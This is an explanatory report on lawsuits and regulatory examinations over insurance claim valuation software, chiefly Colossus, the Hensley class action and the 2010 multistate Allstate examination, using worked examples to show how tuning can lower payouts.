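# Lawsuits over insurance claim valuation software and what they show about auditing tuned decision systems

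## How claim valuation software works and where it can be steered

Insurers use claim valuation software to estimate how much a loss is worth, whether it is an injury, a car wrecked beyond repair or a course of medical treatment. These programs spread through motor insurance in the United States during the 1990s. *Use of Colossus to Measure the General Damages* (Bonnett, 2005) reports that by 2002 twelve of the top twenty insurers in North America were using Colossus, the best-known program for injuries. Injured people, car owners and patients soon sued, alleging that insurers set up or used these systems to pay less than they owed. State regulators have also opened their own inquiries.

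Every claim valuation system has parameters that turn a claim's recorded facts into a recommended amount, and somebody has to set them, which is called tuning. The lawsuits allege steering, which means setting or using a system so that its results favour the organisation that runs it rather than reflect the claim's accurate value.

### Who is involved, and who gains from a low figure

The vendor builds and licenses the software or the data behind it. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system on other people, here the insurer. An adjuster, usually an employee of the insurer, investigates each claim, enters the facts and negotiates. The claimant is the person with the loss, who may be the insurer's policyholder or someone a policyholder injured.

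Vendors of injury software have generally let insurers set the dollar values. Harleston (1999), in *"Colossus" Personal Injury Software*, a research note for Connecticut's legislature, reported that the insurer assigned them. According to Romano and Hunter (2012), in *Low Ball*, insurers signed an agreement with the vendor, Computer Sciences Corporation (CSC), that made the insurers responsible for tuning decisions. Mark Romano had run Colossus tuning at Allstate before joining the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, so the report draws on inside knowledge but also has an advocacy aim.

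The insurer therefore both controls the settings and pays the claim. Bahnsen (2026), in *Auto Claims Payout Trends in the Age of Generative AI*, an analysis for the vendor CCC, put the average payout on a personal motor injury claim above $30,000. Cutting a $30,000 payout by 5 percent saves the insurer $1,500, or $150 million over 100,000 such claims. Claimants see only their own offer and cannot compare it with others. A person injured by a policyholder did not choose the insurer and cannot respond to a low offer by switching to another.

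Low offers are also risky for the insurer. If it refuses a reasonable settlement and a jury then awards more than the policy covers, the policyholder may have to pay the excess, and many states let the policyholder sue the insurer for "bad faith". In a 1929 Texas case that Bonnett describes, an insurer turned down a $4,000 settlement on a policy with a $5,000 limit, and the judgment came to $14,107. The Texas Supreme Court held that the insurer owed the policyholder due care in handling the claim. The threat of such suits probably deters low offers mainly on large claims. Most Colossus settlements were for less than $15,000 when Romano and Hunter wrote, and few people will go to trial over a shortfall of about a thousand dollars.

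### Three families of system

Injury scoring programs estimate general damages, the legal term for pain, suffering and lost enjoyment of life. The adjuster enters the diagnoses, the treatment and the outlook for recovery. The program converts these into severity points, then converts the points into dollars using a curve that the insurer has set. Insurers start by having experienced claims staff meet and price hypothetical injuries by looking at similar settlements and jury verdicts, a process that Plitt (2013) calls "round-tabling" in *When Using Colossus Independent Judgment Is a Must*. They may then check the results against claims the company has already closed. The program adds medical bills and lost wages, which are entered separately. For example, an injury that scores 400 points at $20 a point would give $8,000 for pain and suffering, and $5,000 in bills would bring the total to $13,000.

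Checking whether $8,000 is right requires a benchmark, an independent estimate of the correct value. Pain has no market price. The nearest substitutes are past settlements, which the insurer negotiated, and jury verdicts, which only a small share of claims reach.

Cars are easier to value because people buy and sell them. When a car is a total loss, so badly damaged that repair makes no practical sense, the insurer owes its actual cash value. Washington State's regulations give a typical definition, "the fair market value of the loss vehicle immediately prior to the loss", which is usually less than the price of a new replacement. CCC Intelligent Solutions reported in *CCC Crash Course 2026 Report Finds Higher Severity* (2026) that a record 23.1 percent of claims were flagged as total losses.

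In *Jama v. State Farm Mut. Auto. Ins. Co* (2024), the Ninth Circuit described how State Farm, a large insurer, values a wrecked car. An estimator inspects the car. An outside vendor then searches databases of advertised prices for comparable cars and adjusts those prices, for instance by deducting an amount because it assumes privately owned cars are in worse condition than those on dealers' lots. Some reports also deduct for haggling, a practice that several lawsuits contest. A claims handler checks the mileage, equipment and condition and discusses the valuation with the owner. If they cannot agree, independent appraisers can settle it. State Farm used vendor reports for the first valuation in more than 99 percent of cases. Washington also lets insurers collect quotes from local dealers or average local advertised prices, so an outsider can use one of these methods to produce a benchmark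 and compare it with the vendor's valuation.

Medical systems either price treatment or predict how much care a patient will need. When a patient sees a doctor outside the insurer's network, health insurers pay a percentage of the "usual and customary" local rate, as KFF Health News explained in *WellPoint Reaches Agreement To End Use of Database*. Most of them took that rate from a database run by Ingenix, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth. nH Predict, a tool from another UnitedHealth business, predicts care needs. Families say it overrode physicians' decisions about care after a hospital stay, according to *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, in Becker's Payer Issues. A price can be checked against local fees if someone other than the insurers collects them. A care prediction is harder to check, because a patient whose coverage ends early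 may leave early, which makes a forecast of a short stay look correct.

### Four points where steering can enter

An insurer can lower the result through the calibration data, the parameters, the facts entered for each claim, or pressure on staff to follow the output. The examples below are invented, and all concern the neck injury that scores 400 points.

Suppose the insurer sets its dollar values from ten closed claims of that severity. Nine settled for $8,000, and the tenth claimant went to trial and won $28,000. The average of all ten is $10,000, or $25 a point. Without the verdict it is $8,000, or $20 a point, so excluding that one claim lowers the value of every later claim by a fifth. Whether insurers should drop verdicts is disputed. Romano and Hunter regard a verdict as the best evidence of what a claim is worth, while Bonnett calls verdicts too rare and too erratic to guide a settlement.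 Some exclusions are plainly sound. For example, a payment capped by the policy limit may be far below what the injury was worth. It is useful to check whether an exclusion rule removes low payments as readily as high ones. The source of the data also matters. The Senate Commerce Committee found that all of the data in Ingenix's benchmark products came from the health insurers that bought them, and called the arrangement a "closed loop".

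Changing a parameter is more direct. The insurer keeps all ten claims and calculates $25 a point, but enters $20 because it wants to spend 20 percent less. The neck injury again comes out at $8,000 instead of $10,000. Adjusters don't have to do anything differently or even know about the change. According to Romano and Hunter, lawyers and regulators have mostly looked for this kind of change.

Even when the settings are fair, the software can undervalue a claim if the facts entered are wrong. For example, a claimant's records might show thirty physiotherapy sessions and continuing pain, but an office rule requires the adjuster to count only the first twelve sessions and mark the injury as resolved. The score falls from 400 points to 250, and at $25 a point the value drops from $10,000 to $6,250. Romano and Hunter describe real practices like this, such as encouraging adjusters to choose a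 "no complaint" code for a patient who still needs treatment. They consider the selective use of data harder to detect than a change to the tuning. To find it, an inspector would have to compare the medical records with the entries, claim by claim.

Pressure on staff can change the offer after the program has produced its range. Suppose the program recommends $8,000 to $10,000, but the adjuster thinks, from the file, that the claim is worth $11,000. Any offer above $10,000 needs a manager's signature, and the adjuster's bonus depends on a low average payment, so the adjuster offers $9,000. According to notes from the late 1990s that Romano and Hunter quote, some insurers using Colossus required adjusters to stay inside the range, a policy the industry nicknamed the "hammer", while others let adjusters decide. The range can therefore cap offers at one company and be only advisory at another,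 even if both use the same software with the same settings.

Steering one part of the process can also affect the others. If adjusters under pressure settle 400-point injuries for $9,000, those settlements become the closed claims used in the next round of calibration. An analyst who follows every rule will then compute $22.50 a point instead of the earlier $25, and the data will support the lower figure from then on.

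### Why tuning proves nothing by itself

Insurers would have to tune these systems even if they had no stake in the outcome, because prices differ from place to place. According to the findings attached to the Idaho Department of Insurance's *Consent Order* (2010), which adopted a multistate settlement with Allstate, the company had 119 tuning regions and generally split a state where settlements for similar claims differed by more than 10 percent. With a single national curve, Allstate would have overpaid in some counties and underpaid in others.

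The average payment on an injury claim grew 32 percent in four years, according to CCC Intelligent Solutions. If payments for pain and suffering rose at the same pace, a curve left unchanged for those four years would now give figures about 24 percent below the going rate. The true gap could be smaller or larger because part of the increase is in medical bills, which the program adds without using the curve. Either way, an insurer could hold payments down by leaving the settings alone, and an investigator who looked only for suspicious changes would miss this.

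Vendors usually give consistency as the reason to buy the software. Bonnett shows how much valuations could vary under the older methods, using a hypothetical claim for a broken thigh bone with $50,000 in bills and lost wages and a year of treatment. Multiplying the $50,000 by a factor between three and ten gives $150,000 to $500,000. Paying $100 to $500 for each day of treatment and adding the $50,000 gives $86,500 to $232,500. Two people with the same injury could receive very different sums depending on who handled their claims. Steven Nachman, a deputy superintendent at New York's insurance department who worked on the Allstate case, told the trade publisher CLM that insurers have "every right" to seek uniformity. Romano and Hunter also accept consistency as a legitimate aim, though they think it was seldom the main reason for the purchase. Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, since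 a program that undervalues every claim by 20 percent is still consistent.

### How outsiders get to see the settings

A claimant who suspects steering cannot confirm it from a settlement letter, so most of what the public knows has come through the courts and regulators. In a lawsuit, the main source is discovery, when each side must hand over documents and data and answer questions under oath. Companies often resist, and a judge then decides what they must provide. In *Estate of Gene B. Lokken et al v. UnitedHealth Group Inc* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota had to rule on a discovery motion more than two years after the nH Predict suit began. A court can also issue a protective order to keep discovery material confidential, so the lawyers in a case may see a great deal of evidence that nobody else can.

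Judges and juries can make little of raw settings and claim files without help, so each side hires expert witnesses, such as statisticians or vehicle appraisers, to analyse the material and give an opinion on it, known as expert testimony. The other side can cross-examine these witnesses and challenge their methods.

Class certification is a court's decision to let one lawsuit decide the claims of many people. It often determines whether a case is worth bringing, because a shortfall of a few hundred dollars on one car is less than a statistician would charge.

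Many of these cases end in a settlement in which the defendant pays money or changes its practices without admitting fault, and nobody rules on whether the allegations were true. Allstate, for example, neither admitted nor denied any fault in its 2010 agreement with the regulators.

That agreement came out of a market conduct examination, in which a state insurance regulator inspects how an insurer treats customers and claims. *Market Conduct Regulation* (2025), published by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the regulators' joint body, distinguishes this from a solvency check, which concerns the insurer's financial health. Few plaintiffs could obtain as many files as examiners can, and in the Allstate case examiners received data on nearly two million injury claims. The regulators agreed to keep the examination materials confidential.

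## Colossus and the Hensley lawsuit: tuning an injury valuation program

Colossus began as an attempt to contain costs. *Insider Tells How Some Insurance Companies Rig The System* (Bartelme, 2012), an investigation for a Charleston newspaper, reports that in the 1980s a government-chartered insurer in Australia had claim costs growing 14 percent a year and payments for similar injuries that varied by more than 80 percent. A software company built the insurer a program that imitated its best adjusters. Within a few years, payments were more consistent and costs had stopped rising. American insurers began licensing the program around 1990, and Computer Sciences Corporation (CSC) acquired it in 1996. The main question in *Hensley v. Computer Sciences Corporation*, a class action filed in Arkansas in 2005, was whether insurers were buying consistency or lower payments.

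### From diagnosis to recommended range

The adjuster first summarises the medical records on a "dissection sheet", then picks the claimant's injuries from about 600 codes, such as 7A01 for whiplash of the neck. Each code has a severity value. The adjuster then answers questions about medication, scans, hospital stays, restricted movement, gaps in treatment and earlier injuries. According to Bonnett, more than 10,000 rules determine the next question. The adjuster uses a short form for common neck and back strains and a longer "directed interview" for more complicated injuries.

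The adjuster enters the number of visits and a final prognosis code for each medical specialty involved. Romano and Hunter consider the prognosis code critical to the result. Code B means the patient has no remaining complaint, while code D means the complaint continues and needs future treatment, so code D produces a higher value. The adjuster enters a physician's rating of permanent impairment separately, and the insurer also sets its own prices for that.

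The insurer sets the dollar value of a severity point for each region, which may be a state, a county or a group of zip codes. The program's report, called a "consultation", gives a high figure and a low figure about 20 percent below it, such as $10,000 and about $8,000. If the adjuster decides that the claimant was 10 percent to blame for the accident, the high figure in this example drops to $9,000. Romano and Hunter report that in many cases nobody tells the claimant about the deduction.

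The program leaves out some losses and circumstances, which adjusters have to allow for themselves. Bonnett lists deaths, post-traumatic stress disorder, dental injuries and severe head injuries that affect thinking. Plitt adds factors that could sway a jury, such as the reputation of the claimant's lawyer.

### How an insurer tunes the program

A new licensee starts with a benchmark session, in which CSC helps the licensee's experienced adjusters discuss hypothetical injuries as a group and agree on their values. Those values become the first tuning. Staff then do a closed file study, entering a sample of settled claims into Colossus and comparing its recommendations with what the company paid.

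The comparison uses the payment rate, which is the amount paid divided by the top of the recommended range. James Basham, for example, hurt his back in a 1997 car accident and later became a plaintiff. Colossus gave a range of $6,809 to $7,969 and he settled for $7,168.37, according to Legal Newsline's *ANPAC group chose to fight rather than settle in Miller County, Ark*. His payment rate was 0.90.

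Insurers retune the program periodically, some every year. They extract recent settlements for each region and "scrub" the data, which means removing claims that could distort the analysis. According to Romano and Hunter, these may include claims where the injured person was largely at fault, claims with major disfigurement, payments that reached the policy limit, and settlements more than 50 percent above or below the Colossus recommendation. Staff then plot the remaining settlements and look for other outliers. Some insurers also drop jury verdicts.

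The 50 percent rule measures distance from the program's own figure, so it can skew the results even though it applies the same percentage in both directions. Suppose five people with the same injury settled for $5,000, $7,500, $10,000, $12,500 and $15,000, an average of $10,000, while Colossus recommended at most $8,000. The average payment rate is 1.25, which suggests that the program is set too low. If the rule works from the top of the recommended range, it removes anything above $12,000 or below $4,000, which excludes the two highest settlements and keeps the lowest. The three settlements left after scrubbing average $7,500, for a payment rate of 0.94, so the program appears slightly generous.

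The analyst sorts the remaining claims into $2,500 bands and calculates a payment rate for each band. CSC usually proposes new values, and the insurer decides whether to adopt them. Once staff enter the new values, they apply to every new claim in the region. According to Bonnett, if claims keep settling above the recommendation, the insurer should learn that it has priced the injury too low and raise the value.

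The stated goal is a payment rate of 1.00, at which the top of the range equals what the company has been paying. Romano and Hunter object even to this goal, because an adjuster who must stay inside the range can then match the typical past settlement but never exceed it.

### What a payment rate of 1.25 does

Suppose claims for a particular injury have been settling for $10,000. At a payment rate of 1.00, the top of the range is $10,000 and the bottom is about $8,000. If the insurer aims for 1.25 instead, the top falls to the old minimum of $8,000 ($10,000 divided by 1.25) and the bottom falls to $6,400. Raising the ratio by 25 percent therefore lowers the recommendation by 20 percent for every claim in the region. An insurer that wanted a 15 percent cut would aim for about 1.18.

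A payment rate of 1.25 can also arise innocently, if settlements have risen by 25% since the last tuning. The rate is suspect if the company chose it as a target instead of calculating it from its data.

Two former insiders describe deliberate cuts to the program's values. One of them, Rob Dietz, was an adjuster for Farmers Insurance near Seattle and took part in a benchmark session in about 2000. He told Bartelme that after the group had agreed on fair values, a facilitator announced that the company would reduce them by 20 percent. His account is stronger evidence of steering than a general wish to save money would be, because the cut came after Farmers' own experienced staff had valued the injuries. But it is one man's recollection, and Dietz later left to work with lawyers who sue insurers.

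Romano gave a similar account of Encompass, which Allstate bought from the insurer CNA in 1999. When he replaced CNA's tuning methods with Allstate's, recommended payments fell by 57 percent in the Charleston region of South Carolina and by 18 percent in the rest of the state. Romano said his goal was to save Encompass $33 million over three years, and that he met it. Allstate did not dispute this account when Bartelme asked, but said that regulators had examined its tuning and found no violations of state law. The 57 percent cut is hard to explain as a correction unless CNA had been paying more than twice what the claims were worth, and CNA's figures had seemed fair to Romano.

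### The lawsuit

Georgia Hensley was driving near Texarkana on New Year's Eve 2000 when an underinsured driver struck her car, breaking bones in her face and injuring her spine. She claimed on her own policy with Encompass, which offered her $1,000. In February 2005 her lawyers sued in Miller County, Arkansas. *High court weighs future of a class-action "hellhole"* (Parloff, 2013), a Fortune article, reports that the suit had 15 plaintiffs with policies from seven insurers but named 584 insurers and three software makers as defendants.

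The plaintiffs were claiming under uninsured and underinsured motorist cover, which pays policyholders when the driver at fault has too little insurance or none, so they were suing their own insurers. According to CSC's annual report for fiscal 2009, the plaintiffs accused the defendants of conspiring to use the software to reduce payments, and of concealing both how it evaluated claims and its alleged flaws.

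The lawyers filed eleven days before a federal law took effect that would have let the defendants move the case out of the county court. The defendants tried to move it anyway, and a federal judge sent it back twice, remarking that a conspiracy might be hard to prove but that the plaintiffs deserved the chance (Korris, 2007, *Hartford Insurance puts up $26 million to settle 'Colosuss' class action*). One defence lawyer argued that trying not to overpay claims "is not illegal". That is true, so the plaintiffs had to show that the insurers had paid less than they owed.

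### What the released documents show

Discovery produced millions of pages. The Miller County court lifted confidentiality from some of them, and Hunter quoted from these in an appendix to his 2012 report with Romano.

CSC staff confirmed that customers could tune for a chosen saving. John Tyler, the company's director of Colossus services, testified in 2008 that an insurer that wanted to save 15 percent could set the tuning "to potentially achieve" it. A CSC vice president agreed that the tuning could go up and down like a water spigot. In its June 1996 tuning manual, the company told users to make the decision "based on the desired projected savings, tuning analysis, and management philosophy". That instruction is some of the best evidence in the appendix, because an insurer that only wanted to match local prices would need the analysis but not a savings target.

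CSC also sold the program on savings. One slide described Colossus as developing a settlement range and removing subjectivity. Another listed what Colossus "Really" does, and the first item was "Lowers indemnity payouts" (the money paid on claims). A later slide gave average savings of 19.8 percent. Tyler confirmed a figure of about 19 or 19.8 percent, but only for some customers and at one point in time. When Continuum, the program's previous owner, sold it to Allstate in 1993, it projected savings of about $264 million on injury claims alone. These are a vendor's sales figures and could well be inflated, but they show what the vendor thought its customers wanted.

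According to an internal Allstate memo, the company had tuned Colossus about 20 percent below what its regions had been paying on average. The memo's author told managers to compare each adjuster's average settlement with the Colossus range. The memo also supports part of Allstate's defence, since adjusters could pay above the range if the amount was within their authority. However, the author expected that most would want to stay within the range or below it.

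Other insurers measured savings too. In 1999 a Westfield Insurance employee contacted several of them and took notes. A supervisor at Ohio Casualty reported savings of 30 percent when adjusters used the program correctly. Grange Insurance considered the program ineffective if spending on claims did not fall. St. Paul Insurance left the decision to the adjuster. The notes are second-hand, but the speakers were customers comparing experiences and had no obvious reason to exaggerate for a jury.

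CSC eventually became wary of the word "savings". An internal guide warned its consultants that senior managers at client companies disliked the term and suggested "a more vague term such as 'consistency' or 'benefit'". In May 2005, three months after the lawyers filed Hensley, someone at CSC wrote in an internal email that clients had surely not spent millions of dollars "just to get consistent". But in Claims Journal, a trade publication, an announcement of two new customers promised "consistent payouts on similar bodily injury claims" and did not mention lower ones. Romano and Hunter report that CSC's presentations to officials in several states also left out savings, and they accuse the company of misleading regulators. The goal was not entirely secret, since *COLOSSUS*, an undated product listing credited to the company, described the program as a tool for "controlling costs". The change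 of wording suggests that CSC and its clients saw savings as a legal risk, though a cautious lawyer might give the same advice about lawful savings.

### The McKinsey slides

A separate set of documents concerns why Allstate changed how it handled claims. Allstate hired the consulting firm McKinsey in 1992 and released the firm's slides in 2008, after Florida's regulators threatened to stop it from writing new car policies. In one slide, McKinsey proposed to "radically alter our whole approach to the business of claims". In another, it concluded that "Allstate gains, others must lose" and predicted losses for some claimants, their lawyers and medical providers.

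The slides also divided claimants into two groups. Allstate would settle within 180 days with people who had no lawyer. McKinsey expected this group to account for 90 percent of claims. People who hired lawyers or refused offers would get the "Boxing Gloves", a play on Allstate's "Good Hands" slogan, and could wait three to five years for payment.

Allstate said the slides were part of a large body of work meant to help it investigate claims promptly and evaluate them consistently. Robert Hartwig, president of the industry's Insurance Information Institute, called it "bizarre" to think that the slides had directed the whole industry's claims handling ever since. Romano and Hunter quote the slides from a book by lawyers who were campaigning against Allstate, so the selection is not neutral. The slides are good evidence that Allstate treated the money paid to claimants as money it could win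 back. But they contain no settings, and the memo about tuning Colossus 20 percent lower is much better evidence of what Allstate did with the program.

### Savings that faded

The Insurance Services Office (ISO) sold Claims Outcome Advisor, a rival to Colossus, and was also a defendant in Hensley. Some time after December 2000, ISO sent potential customers a paper on how long the savings from such programs last. ISO accepted that Colossus had saved insurers about 20 percent on average in pilots, but reported that the savings later shrank to between 1 and 7 percent, though the occasional company still saved in the teens.

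ISO's explanation was that adjusters learned to manipulate the program. During a pilot, they entered the facts diligently and settled within the range. Later they learned which answers raised the figure, and reran a claim until Colossus produced the amount they needed to settle it. Many told ISO that they knew how to "outsmart Colossus". ISO called the lost savings "leakage". Its own product recorded every run and could alert the supervisor if an adjuster tried a claim eight or ten times. ISO suggested that such an adjuster probably needed more training. Verisk's current product page, *Claims Outcome Advisor*, shows that ISO's product is still on sale.

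*Kosierowski v. Allstate*, a 1999 case, shows how much the data entered into Colossus can change its valuation. The program first valued the claim at $11,624 to $13,824, while the adjuster thought it was worth $50,000 to $60,000. Two days later someone ran the claim again with different variables, and the range was $50,760 to $61,060. Plitt, who describes the case, does not say which variables changed. The second run may have included facts missing from the first, or somebody may have worked backwards from the adjuster's figure.

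Romano and Hunter presume that adjusters who raised the figure thought claimants deserved more. If so, they were undoing a tuning that was too low, but they may also have been padding claims to close files quickly. Romano and Hunter also treat the paper as credible because ISO was admitting a competitor's success against its own interest. This argument is weak because ISO had to persuade insurers that this kind of software saves money before it could sell them its own version, and it had an obvious reason to present Colossus's savings as short-lived. The 1 to 7 percent figure is therefore a rival's estimate, though the paper's description of adjusters' behaviour is plausible. Romano and Hunter themselves believe that an insurer can keep its savings if it tightly controls data entry and later tuning.

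### The defence

Insurers and CSC have mainly argued that the software makes payments consistent and that it only advises adjusters, who remain free to pay more.

Consistency is a benefit, but it does not save money by itself. Suppose five people with equal injuries had received $6,000, $8,000, $10,000, $12,000 and $14,000. Paying each person $10,000 would be consistent, but would still cost the insurer $50,000. To save 20 percent, it would have to pay each person $8,000. This could still be fair if the old average was too high, and insurers had complained for years about inflated injury claims. According to Bonnett, an Allstate spokesman acknowledged that the company had both overpaid and underpaid claims in the past. The excerpts Hunter published contain no independent benchmark showing that the old average was 20 percent too high, or that it was right.

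The argument about discretion has worked in court. In *Kosierowski*, the adjuster's first offer was $50,000, far above the first Colossus range, and the claimant eventually accepted $80,000. The court held that Colossus was not relevant to the bad faith claim because the adjuster had used his own judgment throughout. In *Milhone v. Allstate* (2003), the adjuster started below the range, moved into it and finished above it. That court also found that Colossus had not bound the adjuster.

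Both rulings concerned a single claimant whose adjuster had departed from the range, so neither decided whether the tuning lowered the thousands of settlements that stayed inside it. Plitt, who advises insurers, argues that most claims will fall within the range because the adjuster agrees with it, so an insurer cannot prove its good faith by pointing to departures. He recommends that adjusters write down their reasoning in every file, including why they picked a particular figure within the range.

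According to the Southeast Texas Record's *CSC settles out of Colossus class action*, Westfield said it had set Colossus from past settlements, never from a savings target, and had a history of paying 40 percent more than the Colossus benchmarks. If that is accurate, Westfield's adjusters were clearly not confined to the program's figures. It also suggests that the program was undervaluing Westfield's claims by a wide margin, which fits poorly with the company's statement that it had set Colossus to reflect actual values.

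### Who chose the evidence

Most of this material was never tested at trial. Hunter selected the excerpts for an advocacy organisation, and millions of other pages remain confidential, including parts of the same depositions. Those pages may contain context that helps the insurers or more evidence against them.

Romano describes tuning that he carried out himself and now considers wrong, and people rarely invent accounts that make them look bad. However, Yerak reported in *Former Allstate claims manager offers insight into computerized auto injury payouts* that Romano had sued Allstate over medical leave and settled for what he called a nominal amount. Romano denied that he was speaking out of resentment. The CSC manual and the Allstate memo independently show savings targets and a 20 percent discount, so his most important claims do not depend on his word alone.

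The organisation claimed more in its publicity than its evidence showed. In the Consumer Federation of America's *Insurers Can Manipulate Computer Systems to Broadly Underpay Injury Claims* (2012), Hunter said the documents revealed that top executives had violated their duty to pay claims fairly "on a huge scale". The published excerpts show that insurers wanted savings, that the vendor taught them how to tune the program for savings, and that several believed they had achieved them. Showing underpayment on a huge scale would require comparing what insurers paid on a large sample of claims with what those claims were worth.

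### Settlements and their totals

Hartford Insurance settled first, in October 2006, and agreed to stop using Colossus. By early 2013, according to Parloff, 23 of the 24 families of insurance companies had settled.

Published totals differ widely, partly because they count different things. In the summer of 2007, Legal Newsline's *'Colossus' class action costing defendants more than $293 million* listed ten approved or proposed settlements. Soon afterwards, Southeast Texas Record's *Discovery battle leads many Colossus defendants to settlements* put the cost of the same ten settlements at more than $347 million. The amounts in either list add up to about $282 million for claimants and $65 million for lawyers, or $347 million in all. The $293 million total probably leaves out an item, and the $52 million benefit in the American Family settlement would account for nearly all of the difference.

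Five years later, Romano and Hunter wrote that class members had received over $400 million. More insurers had settled by then, so a higher total is plausible, but it is much less certain that claimants received that much. Parloff found that the benefits reported to the court were estimates by economists the plaintiffs' lawyers had hired, and that no defendant challenged them because the case was settling. The estimates put a high value on informational websites and on promised changes in company policy. They also assumed that every eligible person would file a valid, notarised claim, though often fewer than 5 percent do.

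Hartford's settlement accounts for $215 million of the $282 million listed for claimants in 2007. If all $215 million had been available in cash and 5 percent of it had been claimed, Hartford would have paid claimants about $10.8 million, compared with $26 million for the lawyers. The amount claimants actually received is unknown, because the plaintiffs' lawyers treated the payments as confidential and the court refused to order disclosure.

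Lawyers' fees are easier to establish, and had passed $177 million in Hensley by early 2013. Parloff also reports $421 million in lawyers' fees, a different figure from the $400 million above. It covers at least 24 class action settlements in Arkansas, many of them unrelated to Colossus.

CSC agreed to settle in February 2009. Jones Day's *Computer Sciences Corporation achieves settlement in computer software class action* (2010), a notice from the law firm that defended CSC, put the number of claimants at more than one million. CSC's settlement provided $28 million for the lawyers' fees and costs. Southeast Texas Record's *The colossal Colossus travesty*, an editorial hostile to the lawsuit, complained that the claimants would "not share a penny". CSC also agreed to publish a website explaining how tuning works, to stop objecting when claimants' lawyers asked for consultation reports, and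 to tell insurers that a Colossus recommendation should not be the only basis for a payment.

The settling insurers admitted using the software but denied the allegations. CSC denied any wrongdoing and cited the expense and risk of continuing the litigation. The court certified each class only for settlement, after the insurer had agreed not to object, so it never decided whether the claims belonged together or had merit. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or because it believes it is right but proving it would cost more than settling.

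The defendants had reason to fear the cost of litigation. Legal Newsline's *Judge Kirk Johnson* reported that the judge had left more than 60 motions undecided while discovery continued. Farmers said it had to produce about 55 million pages in Miller County litigation, at a cost of more than $9 million. 21st Century Casualty Company, part of the same group, argued in a brief to the Supreme Court that the county court would delay class certification until every defendant gave in. These complaints come from interested parties, but the timing of the settlements partly supports them. Hartford and the other early defendants settled in 2006 and 2007, before CSC's staff gave their most damaging testimony in the spring of 2008. CSC settled after that testimony.

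One group of insurers, known as ANPAC, refused to settle and fought a separate case brought by James Basham. He was an awkward plaintiff because his settlement fell inside the Colossus range and, when lawyers asked him what would have been fair, he said $5,000, about $2,000 less than he had received. Few claimants can know what an injury is worth, so his answer is weak evidence about the tuning. Basham died in 2010 and his son took over the case, which later moved to federal court. In *Basham et al v. American National County Mutual Ins Co et al* (2015), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Arkansas dismissed conspiracy claims against two ANPAC companies. It then permanently dismissed every claim against the group under an agreement between the parties, and each side paid its own costs.

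## The multistate examination of Allstate, 2009 to 2010

Hensley ended without a ruling on whether any insurer had paid less than it owed. Regulators had a better chance of finding out because they can inspect an insurer's records on all kinds of claims, including those of people who never hired a lawyer. In March 2009, regulators from several states opened a market conduct examination of Allstate, the first time states had jointly examined a national auto and home insurer over its claims software.

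Steven Nachman of New York's insurance department told CLM that a "cottage industry" of lawsuits and accusations had prompted the inquiry. Steve Parton, general counsel of Florida's regulator, said his office was concerned that Allstate might be "manipulating Colossus" to avoid paying claims. If it was doing so in Florida, it could be doing the same in other states.

### What the examiners did

Florida, Illinois, Iowa and New York led the examination, which took 18 months. They hired a contractor, INS Regulatory Insurance Services, and planned three phases, according to the agreement attached to the Idaho Department of Insurance's order. The contractor would first review how Allstate had handled injury claims since the mid-1990s, then analyse its claims data. It would review individual claim files only if the lead regulators thought this was necessary.

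The contractor reviewed more than a million pages, including training materials, complaint data, McKinsey papers and documents from Hensley. It visited Allstate offices in four states and interviewed more than 40 current and former claims employees. CSC demonstrated Colossus to the examiners both at Allstate and at its own offices in Austin, Texas.

Allstate supplied electronic data on every injury claim in which it had used Colossus, for accidents from 1995 to mid-2009. It also supplied data on every injury claim it paid and closed in 2008, whether or not it had used Colossus. The contractor worked more than 8,500 hours in total.

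The lead regulators then decided that they did not need to review the files, for reasons not given in the agreement. The examiners therefore never checked claimants' medical records against what adjusters had entered in Colossus, and the agreement states that it makes no finding about the payment of any particular claim.

### What the regulators found

The lead regulators "did not identify institutional issues involving underpayment of claims". In the New York State Insurance Department's *Allstate Agrees to $10 Million Regulatory Settlement over Bodily Injury Claims Handling* (2010), Superintendent James Wrynn said "we found no systemic underpayment of bodily injury claims". He still called the issues "serious".

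Those issues concerned Allstate's control over tuning. According to the agreement, managers needed to make sure that staff followed the criteria for choosing past claims and that every region used the same method to decide how many to include. New York said more bluntly in its announcement that Allstate had failed to tune Colossus consistently across its regions.

Nachman told CLM that regional managers had too much discretion over tuning, and that some had entered unnecessary data while leaving out important data such as jury verdicts. He said in ProgramBusiness' *Allstate Agrees to Pay $10M to States in Claims Handling Settlement* that examiners had found "too much subjectivity" in the choice of past claims. He also told Hemenway, an editor at the trade magazine National Underwriter, that Colossus had not always reflected regional differences or recent settlements.

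The agreement includes none of these details and reports "no evidence of improprieties with respect to any particular claim selection or tuning". Both accounts can be true, because a manager can have too much discretion without misusing it. But leaving out verdicts can lower the value of later claims whatever the manager's motive. The regulators did not publish how many regions had left out verdicts or how much this had changed their claim values.

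The agreement gives some of the reasoning behind the main conclusion. Allstate had analysed its tuning every 12 to 18 months, at least ten times in every region. The regulators found no evidence of a rule requiring adjusters to settle within a range of the Colossus figure. An experienced employee called an Evaluation Consultant reviewed each file with the adjuster and set an "Evaluation Range" for negotiation. Allstate settled more than 90 percent of its Colossus claims within that range. The regulators also accepted that Allstate had redesigned its claims process in the 1990s because its injury payments were growing faster than inflation, medical prices and the rest of the industry's payments.

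### What Allstate agreed to

Allstate paid $10 million into a fund to train state examiners to review claims software. Each lead state took $50,000 for expenses, and the participating states shared the remaining $9.8 million in proportion to Allstate's motor liability premiums in each state. According to Hemenway, a state that could not reserve its share for training would put the money in its insurance department's general fund. Claimants received nothing from the fund. The payment was about 4 percent of the $264 million that Colossus's previous owner had projected Allstate would save on injury claims.

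Sources disagree about how many states took part. New York counted 45, as did Insurance Journal's *Allstate Settles Claims Software Complaint with States for $10M* (2010), while Romano and Hunter counted 47. Two states may have signed after New York's announcement, since the agreement let the lead regulators and Allstate waive the signing deadline.

Allstate also agreed to tell claimants that it might use Colossus. The standard letter describes the program's recommendation as "only one factor among many" but does not include the recommendation. Allstate had to combine its main injury claim procedures in one electronic manual and record its reasons whenever it declined a CSC update.

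Allstate's internal auditors had to check whether staff were entering claim data accurately, whether Evaluation Consultants were reviewing files as required, and whether the company was following a new tuning procedure. Their reports would go to Allstate's executives. The lead regulators would separately review compliance every year until the end of 2015, at Allstate's expense. In return, the states agreed not to discipline Allstate over the matters covered by the findings, though they could still pursue individual complaints.

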